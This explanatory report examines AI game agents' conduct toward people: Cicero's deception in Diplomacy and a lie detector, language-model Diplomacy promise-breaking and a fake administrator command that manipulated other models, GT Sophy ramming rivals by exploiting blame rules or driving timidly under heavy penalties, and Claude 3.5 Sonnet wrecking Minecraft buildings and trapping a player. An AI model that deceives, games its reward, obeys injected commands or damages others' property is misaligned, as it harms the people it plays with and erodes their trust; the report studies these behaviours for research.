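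The labels people gave their own messages also had problems. In a sample of 1,611 messages, the senders had marked 75 as lies. Experts agreed with the senders on only 3 of these and identified 13 other lies. In one exchange, Germany asked to keep Burgundy clear. France, a human player, agreed and labelled the message true, but then moved into Burgundy. The player may well have meant it at the time, which is also how Meta's team defended Cicero.

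People thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages to them were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Their suspicions were often wrong. Of the 162 messages from other humans that they suspected, only 5 were among the 45 that the senders had marked as lies. In a survey with 42 responses, about 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently, and about 17% said the same of the AI players.

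People also lied more to Cicero, marking 273 of their messages to it as lies, compared with 45 to other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent, but people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. Of the messages each received, about 5.3% were lies for Cicero and 2.0% for humans, a smaller but still clear difference. The researchers suggest that players believed Cicero wouldn't hold grudges, a reasonable guess given its design. According to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), people lied to Cicero more once they recognised it as an AI.

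### Could players tell which opponents were Cicero?

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people could identify Cicero reliably, though not perfectly. They measured this with an F-score, which combines the share of a player's "AI" guesses that were right with the share of AIs the player found, and is 1 at best. The average rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 by the end of the game. People facing Cicero for the first time reached 0.77, and returning players did better.

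These scores are less impressive than they look, because about two-thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero. If the F-score treats Cicero as the target, a player who labelled all six opponents as AIs would score about 0.8. Still, scores rose during the game and returning players did better, which suggests that people were learning to recognise Cicero. But fewer than 30% of survey responses agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs."

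In Meta's league, where players weren't warned about Cicero, Bakhtin and colleagues found no in-game messages suggesting that anyone had noticed it was a machine. The two results are compatible because people who aren't looking for a machine may overlook odd messages, especially under time pressure.

### Did Cicero win by talking?

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had had the same chance. The average number of supply centres gives a better comparison. Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 as Austria, compared with 1.0 for human players, and 6.9 as Turkey, compared with 1.1. The averages for Italy were close, at 4.1 for Cicero and 3.9 for human players.

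Wongkamjan and colleagues argue that strategy explains these wins better than conversation does. Besides Cicero's low persuasion rate, their main evidence is a separate set of 180 games without human players. Copies of Cicero played all seven countries, and three of them could send messages. These three used ordinary language in a third of the games, could share only information about moves in another third, and sent random messages from old games in the rest.

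The type of message made little difference. Sending information about moves, the best option, gained only 0.2 more supply centres than sending random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), whereas playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

This is good evidence that copies of Cicero don't need to talk to each other, but it applies less directly to games with people. Identical programs can predict each other's moves fairly well, whereas a person may need an explanation or some reassurance before cooperating. The researchers proposed a better test, in which Cicero would play people but send them only information about moves. Jonathan May, a co-author, told USC Viterbi that Cicero "knows what moves to make" but doesn't react much to what other players write.

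A strong player can also upset people through its moves alone. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports expert players' views of Diplodocus, a Meta agent for gunboat Diplomacy, which is played without messages. Gunboat players use certain moves to signal their intentions. In one game, Diplodocus entered an Austrian home centre early, which people would often take as an act of war. It also tended to abandon areas that people would consider vital so it could push into territory that was easier to defend. One expert thought copying this would improve people's average results, but hated the idea of risking a game that was otherwise going well.

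### Detecting offers that are too good to be true

If people are poor at spotting lies, software might help them. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang et al., 2025) introduces CTRL-D, a detector that estimates whether a proposal would benefit a liar. It uses counterfactual reinforcement learning, which here means using the value model from Cicero's training to compare hypothetical outcomes.

The detector first looks for messages in which one player, j, asks another, i, to make a particular move. It translates the message into a proposal with two parts: the action j wants from i, written â_i, and the action j promises in return, â_j. It then considers what i would otherwise have done, a_i, and how j might betray the agreement, a_j. Cicero's value model estimates the future reward u for each combination. From these estimates, CTRL-D calculates three quantities:

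Bait = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j)

Switch = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j)

Edge = u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j)

The bait is what i seems to gain by accepting if j keeps the promise. The switch is what i loses by accepting if j breaks the promise. The edge is how much j gains from i's cooperation when j breaks the promise.

Suppose Austria asks Italy for support and offers help in return. Italy expects to score 0.14 if it sticks to its own plan and Austria helps anyway, 0.18 if both follow the proposal, and 0.09 if Italy cooperates and Austria attacks. The bait, Italy's gain from accepting an honest offer, is 0.04. The switch, Italy's loss if it cooperates and Austria attacks instead of helping, is 0.09. If Austria would score 0.20 by attacking a cooperative Italy but only 0.15 by attacking an Italy that had kept to its own plan, then the edge, Austria's gain from deceiving Italy, is 0.05.

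In the last step, a language model called BERT converts the wording of the message into numbers. A small neural network combines these with the three values and classifies the message as deceptive or not.

The researchers trained and tested the detector on messages from 12 games between humans, in which the players had labelled their own lies. The test set contained 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies. CTRL-D caught 19 of the lies and raised one false alarm, so its precision was 0.950 and its recall 0.238. It could not assess 41 of the 61 lies it missed, because they contained no explicit proposal that it could analyse. When the researchers corrected the translations of the remaining 20 by hand, recall rose to 0.300.

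For comparison, they asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose language model, to judge the same messages. It caught 55% of the lies but flagged nearly half of all messages, and only 9.5% of the messages it flagged were lies. Since 8% of all messages were lies, it did little better than flagging messages at random.

The researchers also ran CTRL-D on Meta's collection of about 40,000 games, which has no lie labels. It flagged 1.4% of the messages they sampled. Human reviewers compared the flagged promises with the players' final orders and confirmed 72.7% as deceptive. This check can show that a player broke a promise, but not whether they meant to or how many lies CTRL-D missed.

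CTRL-D detects the temptation to betray as much as actual dishonesty. Its one false alarm in the first test was a proposal from Germany to Russia, in which Germany kept its word although it could have made a short-term gain by betraying Russia. Such a warning could still be useful if it made a player stop and think before accepting, but Wongkamjan and colleagues have yet to test this in live games. The lies in the labelled test all came from people, so the high precision may not carry over to lies from an AI.

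### General language models at the Diplomacy table

Much of the Diplomacy research on general-purpose language models, which have no special training for the game, includes only AI players. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* compares people's tactics with those of language models, but that comparison doesn't show whether a model keeps its promises to a person.

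Research on promises between Diplomacy programs began before Cicero. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues gave agents a simple protocol for agreeing on joint plans and studied what makes their communication trustworthy. These agents negotiated only with each other, but Wongkamjan and colleagues later applied the paper's idea of counting broken commitments to games with people.

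In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built software that describes the board in words so that almost any language model can play. No human took part in their games. In the main comparison, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small.

The 2025 preprint *Democratizing Diplomacy* measured promise-keeping over eight games for each of several models. Two copies of GPT-4o identified the promises and checked them against the moves that followed. Kimi-K2 broke the largest share of its promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash the smallest. The researchers found no clear relationship between a model's size and its reliability. The promises that models broke most often were to support another player or to join an attack. The results depend on how well GPT-4o recognised promises, and these 2025 models are no longer the latest.

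Staying on good terms with other players may hurt an agent's results. OpenAI's o3 maintained positive relationships even when it had a large army, and Duffy and colleagues suspected that this made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. To test this, they compared o3 with Kimi-K2 in games with and without messages. o3 led by 3.1 points on the study's scoring scale without messages, but by a statistically insignificant 0.65 with them. This fits their explanation, but Kimi-K2 may also have been better at using conversation to make up for weaker tactics.

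A separate experiment compared lying with other ways to win over hostile countries. The researchers set up a position in which every other country regarded Turkey as an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey which method to use, with 20 trials per method. Lying and sincere apology worked much better than reasoning or appeals to empathy and fairness. Because the models were told to lie, the results don't show how often they would choose to.

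All the other countries in that experiment were copies of one model, Mistral-Small, which may be unusually easy to fool. Turkey had about as much success with a message containing a fake administrator command to answer "Yes, my liege." The command, which a human player would probably have ignored, shifted the other players' allegiance more than twice as far as the best ordinary method did.

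## How was a racing agent taught not to ram other drivers?

GT Sophy, Sony's agent for the Gran Turismo racing games, doesn't exchange messages with the people it races, so it can mistreat them only through its driving, by hitting their cars or blocking them unfairly. This was hard to prevent because racing has no exact definition of a foul, and some of the designers' attempts to teach the agent etiquette made it more aggressive.

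Sony AI built GT Sophy with Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes Gran Turismo. They wanted the agent to beat the world's best players of Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic racing simulator for the PlayStation 4. It used reinforcement learning to learn from its own driving, without copying human drivers.

### What stewards judge and what the agent detects

Human referees called stewards judge conduct in competitive races, both on real tracks and in the game. According to *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), stewards review each incident immediately and decide which drivers, if any, to penalise. The game forces a penalised car to slow to 100 km/h in certain parts of the track. Cars often touch by accident, and stewards tolerate a little contact. Beyond that the rules are ambiguous, so stewards consider the context,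 including how the contact affected the cars. For example, a tap that does no harm on a straight can send a car spinning at the entrance to a corner.

GT Sophy had much less information. Ten times a second, it received the positions, velocities and accelerations of nearby cars, plus a flag that showed whether it had touched one of them, but not who had caused the contact or whether a steward would object. In Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), the researcher Alisa Devlic recalls that the team had neither precisely defined rules nor a dataset to learn from.

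The agent earned reward for moving along the track and lost it for leaving the track or hitting a wall. With only these terms, it learned to follow a fast opponent instead of risking a crash by overtaking, so the designers added a passing reward:

Passing reward = Σ (L_i − L′_i)

L_i is the distance along the track from the agent to opponent i, positive when the opponent is ahead, and L′_i is the same distance a tenth of a second later. The sum covers opponents up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. If the agent goes from 5 metres behind an opponent to 5 metres in front, it earns 10 points before weighting.

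The formula measures only the gap between the cars, so the agent earns those 10 points whether it drives around the rival or knocks the rival backwards.

Training also gave little weight to distant consequences. The designers discounted future rewards by about 1% per step, so a reward ten seconds away counted roughly a third as much as an immediate one. They did not account for a grudge that a rival might carry into the next race.

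### Penalising every collision

The designers began by penalising the agent for any collision, whoever had caused it. They then tested the agent against some of Polyphony Digital's best racers. In *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship*, MacAlpine, MacGlashan and Devlic (2022) report that it was sometimes too cautious, braking near opponents and giving way when they approached.

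To show the effect more clearly, the team trained another agent with very large collision penalties. When it raced against people or the game's built-in AI, it pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove around the track alone.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose overtaking a car earns 10 points but carries a 20% risk of accidental contact. If the penalty for contact is 100 points, the average penalty per attempt is 20 points, so the agent does better by staying back. With a 5-point penalty, the average falls to 1 point and overtaking is clearly worthwhile. Skill matters too, because an agent good enough to cut the risk to 2% would gain from overtaking even with a 100-point penalty.

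An extremely cautious agent is open to exploitation. If GT Sophy always gave way, a human who noticed could steer towards it and take its place on the track. The designers wanted an agent that no one could force off the road.

### Penalising only the agent's own fouls

The team next tried to penalise only the collisions the agent had caused. One idea was to train a classifier to decide which car was to blame, but the team didn't have enough collisions that people had already judged. The designers instead wrote rules by hand, using the few examples they had and conversations with stewards from esports matches.

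MacAlpine and colleagues write that under every version of these rules, the agent found a way to collide with opponents without incurring a penalty. As an invented example, suppose a rule always penalizes a car that hits another from behind. An agent could then swerve in front of a faster car and brake, and the other driver would get the penalty.

Wurman and colleagues found that trying to model blame more accurately produced agents that stewards and test drivers considered much too aggressive. Each rule that excuses the agent from blame allows some kind of contact without penalty, and an agent that practises for thousands of hours has many chances to discover it. Unlike a steward, who can call a new trick a foul as soon as they see it, a fixed formula keeps rewarding the trick until someone rewrites the formula.

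The problem became urgent just over a week before GT Sophy's first public event, in July 2021. In an internal test against Polyphony Digital's racers, the agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked aggressively when anyone tried to pass. The feedback was that stewards would disqualify the agents from the real event for poor sportsmanship.

Sony AI's 2026 retrospective describes the agents as crashing into opponents "on purpose". This is true in the limited sense that training favoured the contact because it moved rivals out of the way. But the agents gained only places from the crashes, and nothing from upsetting a rival, so their conduct was closer to greedy play than to griefing.

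### The penalties that worked

With a week left, the team adjusted the training settings, trained a new batch of agents and tested them to find the best. The main change combined a small penalty for any contact with larger penalties for the worst kinds. The designers tuned the weight of each penalty by hand for each track, then added the weighted penalties together.

The any-collision penalty was the simplest:

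Any-collision penalty = −1 if the agent is touching another car, and 0 otherwise

The main advantage of this penalty is that it applies to all contact, whoever is at fault, so the agent can't exploit a gap in the rules about blame. In the invented example, an agent that shoves a rival aside now gains 10 points and loses 5, while a skilled agent that passes cleanly keeps nearly all of its 10. But if the agent can't pass without contact, it still gains points by shoving. The penalty weights therefore had to be high enough to discourage shoving but not so high that the agent became timid again.

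The rear-end penalty depends on how hard the agent hits a car in front:

Rear-end penalty = −Σ ‖v − v_i‖²

Here v is the agent's velocity and v_i is the velocity of the car it has hit. The sum includes only cars that are ahead of the agent and in contact with it. If the agent is travelling at 210 km/h and hits a car travelling at 200 km/h in the same direction, the closing speed is 10 km/h and the penalty is 10², or 100, before weighting. At 220 km/h, the closing speed doubles to 20 km/h and the penalty quadruples to 400. A nudge at a closing speed of 5 km/h gives a penalty of 25.

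Squaring the speed roughly matches the stewards' tolerance for light contact. The stewards also consider where contact happens, but the agent gets the same penalty for a 10 km/h bump on an empty straight as at the entrance to a corner, where the other driver may lose control. The squared term also produced some very large penalties that made training unstable, so the designers limited how much any one update could change the part of the system that estimates future rewards.

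The third penalty, for unsporting collisions, applied only on the Circuit de la Sarthe, the home of the 24 Hours of Le Mans, where the cars could exceed 300 km/h. Agents had particular trouble avoiding collisions there, but raising the any-collision penalty made them drive very timidly. The designers instead added this penalty for contact that was probably the agent's fault. It applied if the agent hit an opponent from behind or from the side on a straight. It also applied to any collision in a curve, unless an opponent had run into the back of the agent.

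This was another rule for assigning blame, and it was probably no more accurate than the earlier ones. But its mistakes mattered less, because the agent still received the any-collision penalty for contact that the rule missed.

The small penalty for any contact did not bring back the timid driving of the first tests, partly because the agents had become better drivers. They had larger neural networks, had practised difficult situations such as crowded starts, and received better information about the cars around them.

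An early version of GT Sophy sensed opponents with virtual rays that measured the distance to the nearest car in each direction. The rays could miss a car that was between them, and they didn't show whether a car was speeding up or slowing down. The team then tried dividing the area around the agent into a grid, but the agent couldn't detect a second car in the same cell, and its decisions could change abruptly when a car crossed between cells. The final version used two lists of nearby cars, one for those ahead and one for those behind, with the position and movement of each, so the agent could tell when the car in front began to brake and had a better chance of avoiding it.

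### Why practice partners mattered

Many game-playing agents improve by competing against copies of themselves, but this did not prepare GT Sophy for people. A person entering a difficult corner may brake a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would. An agent that has practised only against its own copies won't expect this and may run into the back of the person's car. Wurman and colleagues point out that an opponent's poor move can get the other player penalised in racing, but not in chess or Go.

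The designers therefore had GT Sophy practise against a mixture of opponents, including the game's slower built-in AI and well-behaved agents from earlier experiments. They compared this mixture with two alternatives, training five agents from scratch with each set of opponents. They then entered each agent in seven-lap races on Sarthe, with four copies of it against four copies of the version of GT Sophy that raced in October 2021. They recorded the average team score over ten races, where 19.5 meant a tie, and counted "questionable collisions", a rough measure of how often a steward might have given a penalty.

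Agents that had practised only against the built-in AI had middling scores and caused many collisions. The built-in cars behaved too much alike, so the agents never learned to handle other kinds of driving. The agents needed to practise against a variety of drivers, not simply slower or gentler ones.

The team also trained agents against partners that were prone to causing accidents. The agents it trained this way became too timid to compete, which MacAlpine and colleagues call a kind of "learned helplessness". If being near another car usually leads to a collision, whatever the agent does, it can protect its reward only by keeping away. Agents that practised against the mixture had the highest scores and the fewest questionable collisions.

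In a separate test, the team trained some agents without the any-collision penalty and others with no collision penalties at all. Agents trained with fewer penalties were notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. The chart for this test goes up to 120 questionable collisions per race, compared with 50 on the chart for practice partners. Removing the penalties therefore seems to have done more harm than choosing the wrong partners, although both mattered.

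AI agents drove every car in the races where collisions were counted, so the counts don't show how often each version would have hit a human driver's car. The judgements of the test drivers and stewards are better evidence of how people would have received each version.

### Choosing which version would race

GT Sophy's behavior depended on both its reward function and which version of the agent the team chose from the thousands it had saved. An agent's skills kept shifting from one stage of training to the next, even after its overall performance had stopped improving, so one version might be slightly better at overtaking but slightly worse in a tight series of corners.

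Human judgement in choosing the final agent made up for some of what the penalties couldn't express. The team first ran automatic tests and kept the versions with the best combinations of lap time, collisions and time off the track. These versions then took a set of skill tests, and a committee reviewed the scores, plots and videos to find those that seemed both competitive and well behaved. After a tournament between the remaining versions, the committee picked the ones most likely to beat the human drivers with few penalties. Test drivers at Polyphony Digital then raced the finalists, and the team considered the drivers' opinions when making the final choice.

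The start at Sarthe was the hardest part to get right. All eight cars accelerated from a standstill and soon reached a chicane, a tight sequence of bends. Eight copies of GT Sophy could get through fairly smoothly, but there was always a fair amount of bumping when human drivers took part. The team tried many reward functions to train a version of GT Sophy that its test drivers accepted and that didn't lose too many places. In the October race, they used this version for the first 2,100 metres, then switched to a slightly more competitive one.

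### Conduct and results against people

On 2 July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy raced as a team against four of the world's best Gran Turismo players. They ran three races, with 10 points for first place, 1 for last, and double points on Sarthe. The human team won 86 to 70, although a copy of GT Sophy won two of the races and, according to Polyphony Digital, GT Sophy set the fastest lap in all three.

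The agents received two collision infractions and one warning, while the humans received one infraction. This was a large improvement on the internal test just over a week earlier, but it doesn't show that the agents drove as cleanly as the humans.

In the rematch on 21 October, GT Sophy took first and second place in every race and won by 104 points to 52. The team had enlarged its neural network, improved its training and practice partners, and made small changes to the rewards. Avoiding contact was again a challenge at Sarthe, where the copy that started in front collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off the track and fell to last place, but recovered to win. GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact there, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

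There were so few incidents that one different decision by a steward would change the comparison, so the races don't show whether GT Sophy was more or less considerate than a person. Its wins do show that it could beat top players while staying within what stewards would tolerate.

GT Sophy also had an advantage over human drivers because it reacted in about 23 to 30 milliseconds, whereas professional athletes typically take 200 to 250. This advantage was not essential to its speed, because agents that the team retrained with delays of up to 250 milliseconds still set superhuman lap times on the one track tested.

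GT Sophy could also see cars behind it as clearly as those in front, while people had to check their mirrors or look around. Wurman and colleagues say it did not intentionally exploit human blind spots, because all its practice partners could see in every direction. The same training may have left it unprepared for a person who turns into a car they haven't noticed, because none of its practice partners could make that mistake.

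The human drivers spoke warmly of racing against the agent. Takuma Miyazono, who raced in both events, said that he "completely forgot" he was playing against an AI. Polyphony Digital published his comment on a page promoting the project, so it is weak evidence of what players in general thought.

### Later work on racing etiquette

Researchers still have trouble measuring sportsmanship. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tests whether a language model can write a racing agent's reward function from a description in ordinary language. It uses the total time an agent spends touching other cars as a proxy for bad sportsmanship. The researchers trained five GT Sophy agents and set the limit at the longest contact time among them. They set a similar limit on time spent off the track and counted any new agent that exceeded either limit as finishing last.

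The researchers acknowledge that this favours GT Sophy, which passes by definition. Contact time is also a crude substitute for a steward's judgement. A quick hit that sends someone off the road may add less to the total than two cars rubbing harmlessly along a straight, and the agent's total includes contact that other drivers caused. They note that developers typically rely on human experts for agents that will appear in a finished game.

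Contact time can still show problems that are missing from race results. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) describes an agent that drives using camera images instead of exact data about other cars. On Sarthe, it outperformed most of the human champion's recorded races but spent more time in contact with other cars. GT Sophy had less contact than this agent because its precise data helped it avoid collisions at the first corner, but it treats each opponent as a single point and can't tell which way the car is facing.

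Another approach is to build rules of etiquette into the planner that chooses an agent's moves. *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (2025) takes this approach, arguing that earlier research on autonomous racing largely overlooked sportsmanship. One of its rules forbids a driver from deliberately cutting in so that the car behind must brake or risk a crash. A developer can read and change such a rule more easily than a habit learned from rewards, but someone still has to define a deliberate cut precisely enough for a program to apply the rule. The researchers tested their planner only in simulations.

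It may also be possible to change a trained agent's driving style. Sony AI describes a method, Residual-MPPI, that adds a planner on top of GT Sophy and can make it drive more conservatively with as few as 100 laps of data. An alternative that retrains part of the system needs about 80,000 laps.

### The versions released to players

Ordinary players first raced GT Sophy in February 2023, in a limited-time mode of Gran Turismo 7 called Race Together. Three copies started ahead of the player in slower cars and a fourth started behind in a faster one, so the player had to overtake and defend. GTPlanet's *Hands On With Gran Turismo Sophy* describes a race in which the tester feared that the agent would take advantage of a mistake by diving down the inside of a corner, perhaps with some contact, but it did not. Gamer Matters' *How’s It Like Racing Against “Superhuman” AI in Gran Turismo 7* calls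 the agents' cornering aggressive, but means their speed and tight lines, not collisions.

GT Sophy 2.0 became a permanent part of the game in November 2023, with 340 cars and nine tracks. Version 2.1 followed in March 2025 and let players set up their own races against the agent. Sony AI says it trained this version to show greater sportsmanship, but its retrospective includes no collision or penalty figures for any public release. Winning had also become less important, because the developers wanted both beginners and experts to enjoy the races. The reward terms from 2021 may therefore not describe how the newer versions learned.

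Version 3.0 came out in December 2025 in a paid expansion called the Power Pack. A highly rated player who reviewed it in DG-EDGE's *Gran Turismo 7* found the agent "aggressive, intelligent, and unpredictable", and its pace oddly inconsistent on some tracks. O'Carroll's *Game review* lists the agent among the expansion's strengths, calling it "challenging, aggressive and vindictive. Just like a human!" The 2021 agent could not have taken revenge, because its network received only the current state of the race and kept no record of who had hit it. If version 3.0 works the same way, any vindictiveness is the player's interpretation. Both reviewers were reporting impressions and did not count collisions.

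An update due on 10 December 2026 will make GT Sophy 3.0 available without the Power Pack, according to TecStudio's *Gran Turismo 7 recebe sete carros e Autumn Ring em atualização* (2026). The update will also add wet tracks, more circuits and grid starts. Many more people will then be able to race against it from a crowded grid, where the 2021 version had the most trouble avoiding human drivers.

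## What have language-model agents done to people on shared Minecraft servers?

In 2024, at least one language-model agent in Minecraft damaged players' buildings and got in their way while trying to do what they had asked. Such agents usually face no penalty like the one given to GT Sophy, a racing agent that lost points whenever it touched another car.

Minecraft players dig up blocks and build with them. On a shared server, whatever an agent breaks stays broken until somebody repairs it. The best-known incidents come from informal posts about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic has long since replaced.

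### How a language model plays

A language model usually plays Minecraft through software such as Mineflayer, an open-source library that lets JavaScript code control a character, rather than by seeing the graphics and pressing keys. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), for example, the agent writes a short program, such as one that walks to a certain place and mines all the iron ore within 16 blocks. Mineflayer runs it and sends back text with the character's position, health and inventory, what the program found, and any errors. The agent reads this and writes the next program.

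The median program ran for 33.5 seconds. An agent received chat messages in the output of its next program, so a person who typed "stop" might have to wait before the agent read it. The agents also kept notes on unfinished work, useful places and past mistakes, because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

These agents have improved quickly. In *Orak* (2025), the best models could craft a diamond pickaxe but failed to make an enchanting table or a Nether portal within 100 steps. In October 2026, Faldor and colleagues reported that four Gemini 4 Argon agents had defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, after 27 hours and 14 minutes. An agent can now work in a shared world for more than a day without supervision, so it has much more time to do damage.

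How much damage an agent can do depends largely on whether it can use server commands. An ordinary player has to walk to a block and dig it out, but commands let a player teleport or change blocks from a distance. A single /fill command can replace up to 32,768 blocks, a cube 32 blocks wide, and a person's house would easily fit inside.

The dragon-slaying agents played without server commands, but developers don't always set such limits. The documentation for *Minecraft MCP Bot*, which connects language models to Mineflayer, warns that a model can run any Mineflayer command without checks, including destructive ones. Mindcraft, the software behind the best-known 2024 incidents, can also let a model write and run its own code. This feature is off by default because the code could harm the computer it runs on, and Mindcraft's developers warn against ever enabling it on a public server.

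### What happened on the 2024 server

Micael's *AI trying to play Minecraft* reproduces a first-hand account by repligate, a pseudonymous X user who played on a server with two Claude models. Opus was harmless, mostly because it role-played in chat instead of acting in the game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more effective. When the players said they needed gold, it set out to collect as much as possible, wrote self-critical notes in a diary and changed its strategy when something failed.

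The players rarely saw Sonnet gathering materials, but they found the holes it had dug, and repligate often fell into them. Sonnet sometimes brought its finds back to a chest in the players' house. It smashed the windows every time it went in or out instead of using the door, so the players could tell when it had visited.

The players later asked Sonnet to protect them. It began teleporting between them every few seconds and killing any threats it found. This worked well, and monsters never threatened repligate. Then someone asked Sonnet to protect repligate in particular, and it wrote a routine that also built a barrier around them. At first, repligate thought Sonnet was attacking. When repligate tried to run away, the code tracked their new position and kept trying to wall them in.

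The newsletter writer thezvi describes another incident second-hand in *AI #87*. Sonnet set out to build a tree house and used the command collectBlocks("jungle_logs",15) to gather 15 jungle logs. The command could take logs from buildings as well as trees, so Sonnet started taking apart someone's house, until the owner noticed and told it to stop. In another version of the story, the agent chops down a player's tree house when that player asks for wood.

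These anecdotes can't show how often such things happened. Repligate called Sonnet's behaviour the closest thing they had seen to catastrophic AI misalignment in real life, so they may have focused on the most alarming moments. The thread also gives no count of the requests that Sonnet carried out without trouble.

People have tried later models in Minecraft, but mostly to see what they could do. The Tom's Guide article *Claude was given access to Minecraft and it built a mansion* described what an upgraded Claude built, and *Orak* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet's crafting, but neither shows whether a newer model would use the door.

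### Why it broke things

Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have interpreted requests too literally. A person who asks a friend for gold expects the friend not to leave deep holes where everyone walks, but wouldn't think to say so. Sonnet could probably have explained that people dislike falling into holes. But the request didn't include an instruction to consider this before digging, and the goal of getting gold was constantly in front of it.

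The request for protection went wrong in a similar way. A wall keeps monsters out but also stops the player from playing. Similarly, when GT Sophy's collision penalties were too high, it avoided crashes by waiting at the side of the road.

Ownership was a harder problem because the game doesn't record it. The developer of a tree-felling plugin explains in its *F.A.Q* that Minecraft doesn't store whether a player placed a block or the game generated it, because this would make world files much larger. The plugin therefore can't reliably spare the logs in a player's house. It could look for leaves or air around the logs, but the developer says such checks tend to be clumsy and slow down the server.

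A simple collection command therefore doesn't distinguish a jungle log in a wall from one in a tree. Sonnet could tell the software to collect wood without looking at the house. If it had needed to find and inspect each log first, it would have been more likely to notice the doors and furniture nearby.

Server operators can add the missing records with a plugin such as CoreProtect, which is on the plugin list in *Tildes Minecraft Weekly*. It logs every change to blocks and containers and lets anyone on the server look them up. People normally use these logs after something has gone wrong, but an agent could check them before breaking a block. It would still need to know whether the owner would mind, since players often abandon old buildings or let friends take materials.

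The agent also had no apparent reason to avoid side effects. Suppose collecting a log takes 20 seconds from a distant tree and 3 seconds from a nearby house. If only speed matters, the agent does better by taking the house apart. If breaking a player-placed block adds a 60-second penalty, the tree is better. But the penalty works only if the agent can tell which blocks players have placed.

The language model may not have decided to break the windows. Repligate suggested that going through the glass might have been the path of least action. Glass breaks faster than wood or stone in Minecraft, so route-finding software that could dig but couldn't reliably open doors would tend to go through a window. The model might have given only a command to go to the chest. In that case, better judgement would have helped only if the model had noticed the damage and changed the route.

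According to thezvi, the philosopher Seth Lazar proposed adding a verifier, or an agent that can recognise the morally relevant features of a new situation. Thezvi thought this was necessary but expected it to raise further questions. For example, a verifier could stop Sonnet from demolishing a house, but it would have to decide what to do about an abandoned one.

### Was it griefing?

Sonnet destroyed property and obstructed a player, but there is no sign that it meant to upset anyone, as the term "griefing" usually implies. It made the holes while searching for gold and built the walls in response to a request for protection. "Norm violation" is a better term because it doesn't depend on intent. For example, people who share a house expect each other to use the door, even if they mean no harm by doing otherwise.

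If a person smashed the same windows on every visit, the other players would soon assume that the person had seen the damage, knew nobody liked it, and was doing it on purpose. It isn't clear that Sonnet had noticed the damage, and repligate doesn't mention anyone asking it to use the door. In the tree-house story, the owner objected and the demolition apparently stopped. An agent that kept going after such an objection would be much closer to griefing.

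The pursuit of repligate is more ambiguous, though the experience was frightening. A person would see that someone running away from a half-built wall doesn't want to be inside it, but Sonnet's code treated the escape only as a change of position. If the model had written the code in advance and wasn't following what happened, it may not have detected that repligate was trying to get away.

Even an agent that damages nothing can break a server's norms. In *Minecraft Build Bot*, a parent who used AI to design Minecraft structures says his son would disown him if he used the /setblock command on the family's server. The command makes blocks appear instantly, so the world would no longer be a "natural" survival world, where players have to gather their materials. The parent's next idea was an agent that would gather the materials itself, which would respect his son's rule, but the agent would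 have to identify which materials it could take.

### The diamond-block experiment

For a hackathon run by the AI safety organisation Apart Research, Andrzejewski and a partner tested whether an agent could pursue a goal without affecting anything outside a set area. They told it to turn a zone of 100 by 100 by 320 blocks into diamond. Each /fill command can change only a limited number of blocks, so the agent would need at least 98 commands to fill the zone's 3.2 million.

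Each time the agent finished running a set of commands, the software prompted it with the word "Continue". The original goal stayed at the top of the prompt, followed by the agent's last ten actions. The software dropped older actions to keep the prompt from growing too long.

At first, the agent tried many commands, including ones that created chests of diamonds, copied diamond structures and made diamonds appear on creatures. Some of its commands affected things outside the zone, and at times they crashed the game. One cause was the selector @e, which targets entities, including players and animals, and isn't limited to an area unless the command specifies one. An agent can therefore affect things outside a boundary without intending to.

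The team told the agent to use only /fill, with coordinates inside the zone. This prevented the crashes, but the agent gradually abandoned its goal. It placed only diamond blocks for the first 5 to 10 actions, then began adding diamond ore at action 14 and gold ore at action 22. Over the next 20 actions, it moved towards building a castle of gold, glass and end stone. The change began at about the same point in several trials.

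Andrzejewski calls this "goal drift" and suggests it began with an unlikely word choice, such as "diamond_ore" instead of "diamond_block", which then appeared in the list of recent actions and made similar choices more likely. This is plausible given how language models generate text, but the team didn't test it directly. The prompt may also have contributed, because it told the agent to be creative and maximise "diamonds" without specifying diamond blocks. Diamond ore arguably met that request, though gold ore did not.

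The team then added a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to check the agent's actions periodically and remind it of the goal when it drifted. The checker had no memory of earlier checks, so it didn't build up a long history that could lead it astray too. The agent failed all five attempts to fill the zone before the team developed this system, and afterwards it succeeded in all five without affecting the surroundings.

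If the two sets of attempts had been equally likely to succeed, five successes in ten attempts would have favoured the later set this strongly with a probability of 1 in 252. The improvement was therefore probably real, but the team had also refined the prompt during the project, so the checker may not account for all of it. Andrzejewski reports that the checker eliminated the drift, but also that the safety system struggled to recognise subtle drift and at first missed some effects outside the zone.

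Players could message the agent while it worked, but it acted too fast for them to intervene. By the time a human tester noticed a problem, the agent had moved on to another part of the task. Protecting a house from such an agent requires a limit that applies before a command runs, since a complaint afterwards may come too late.

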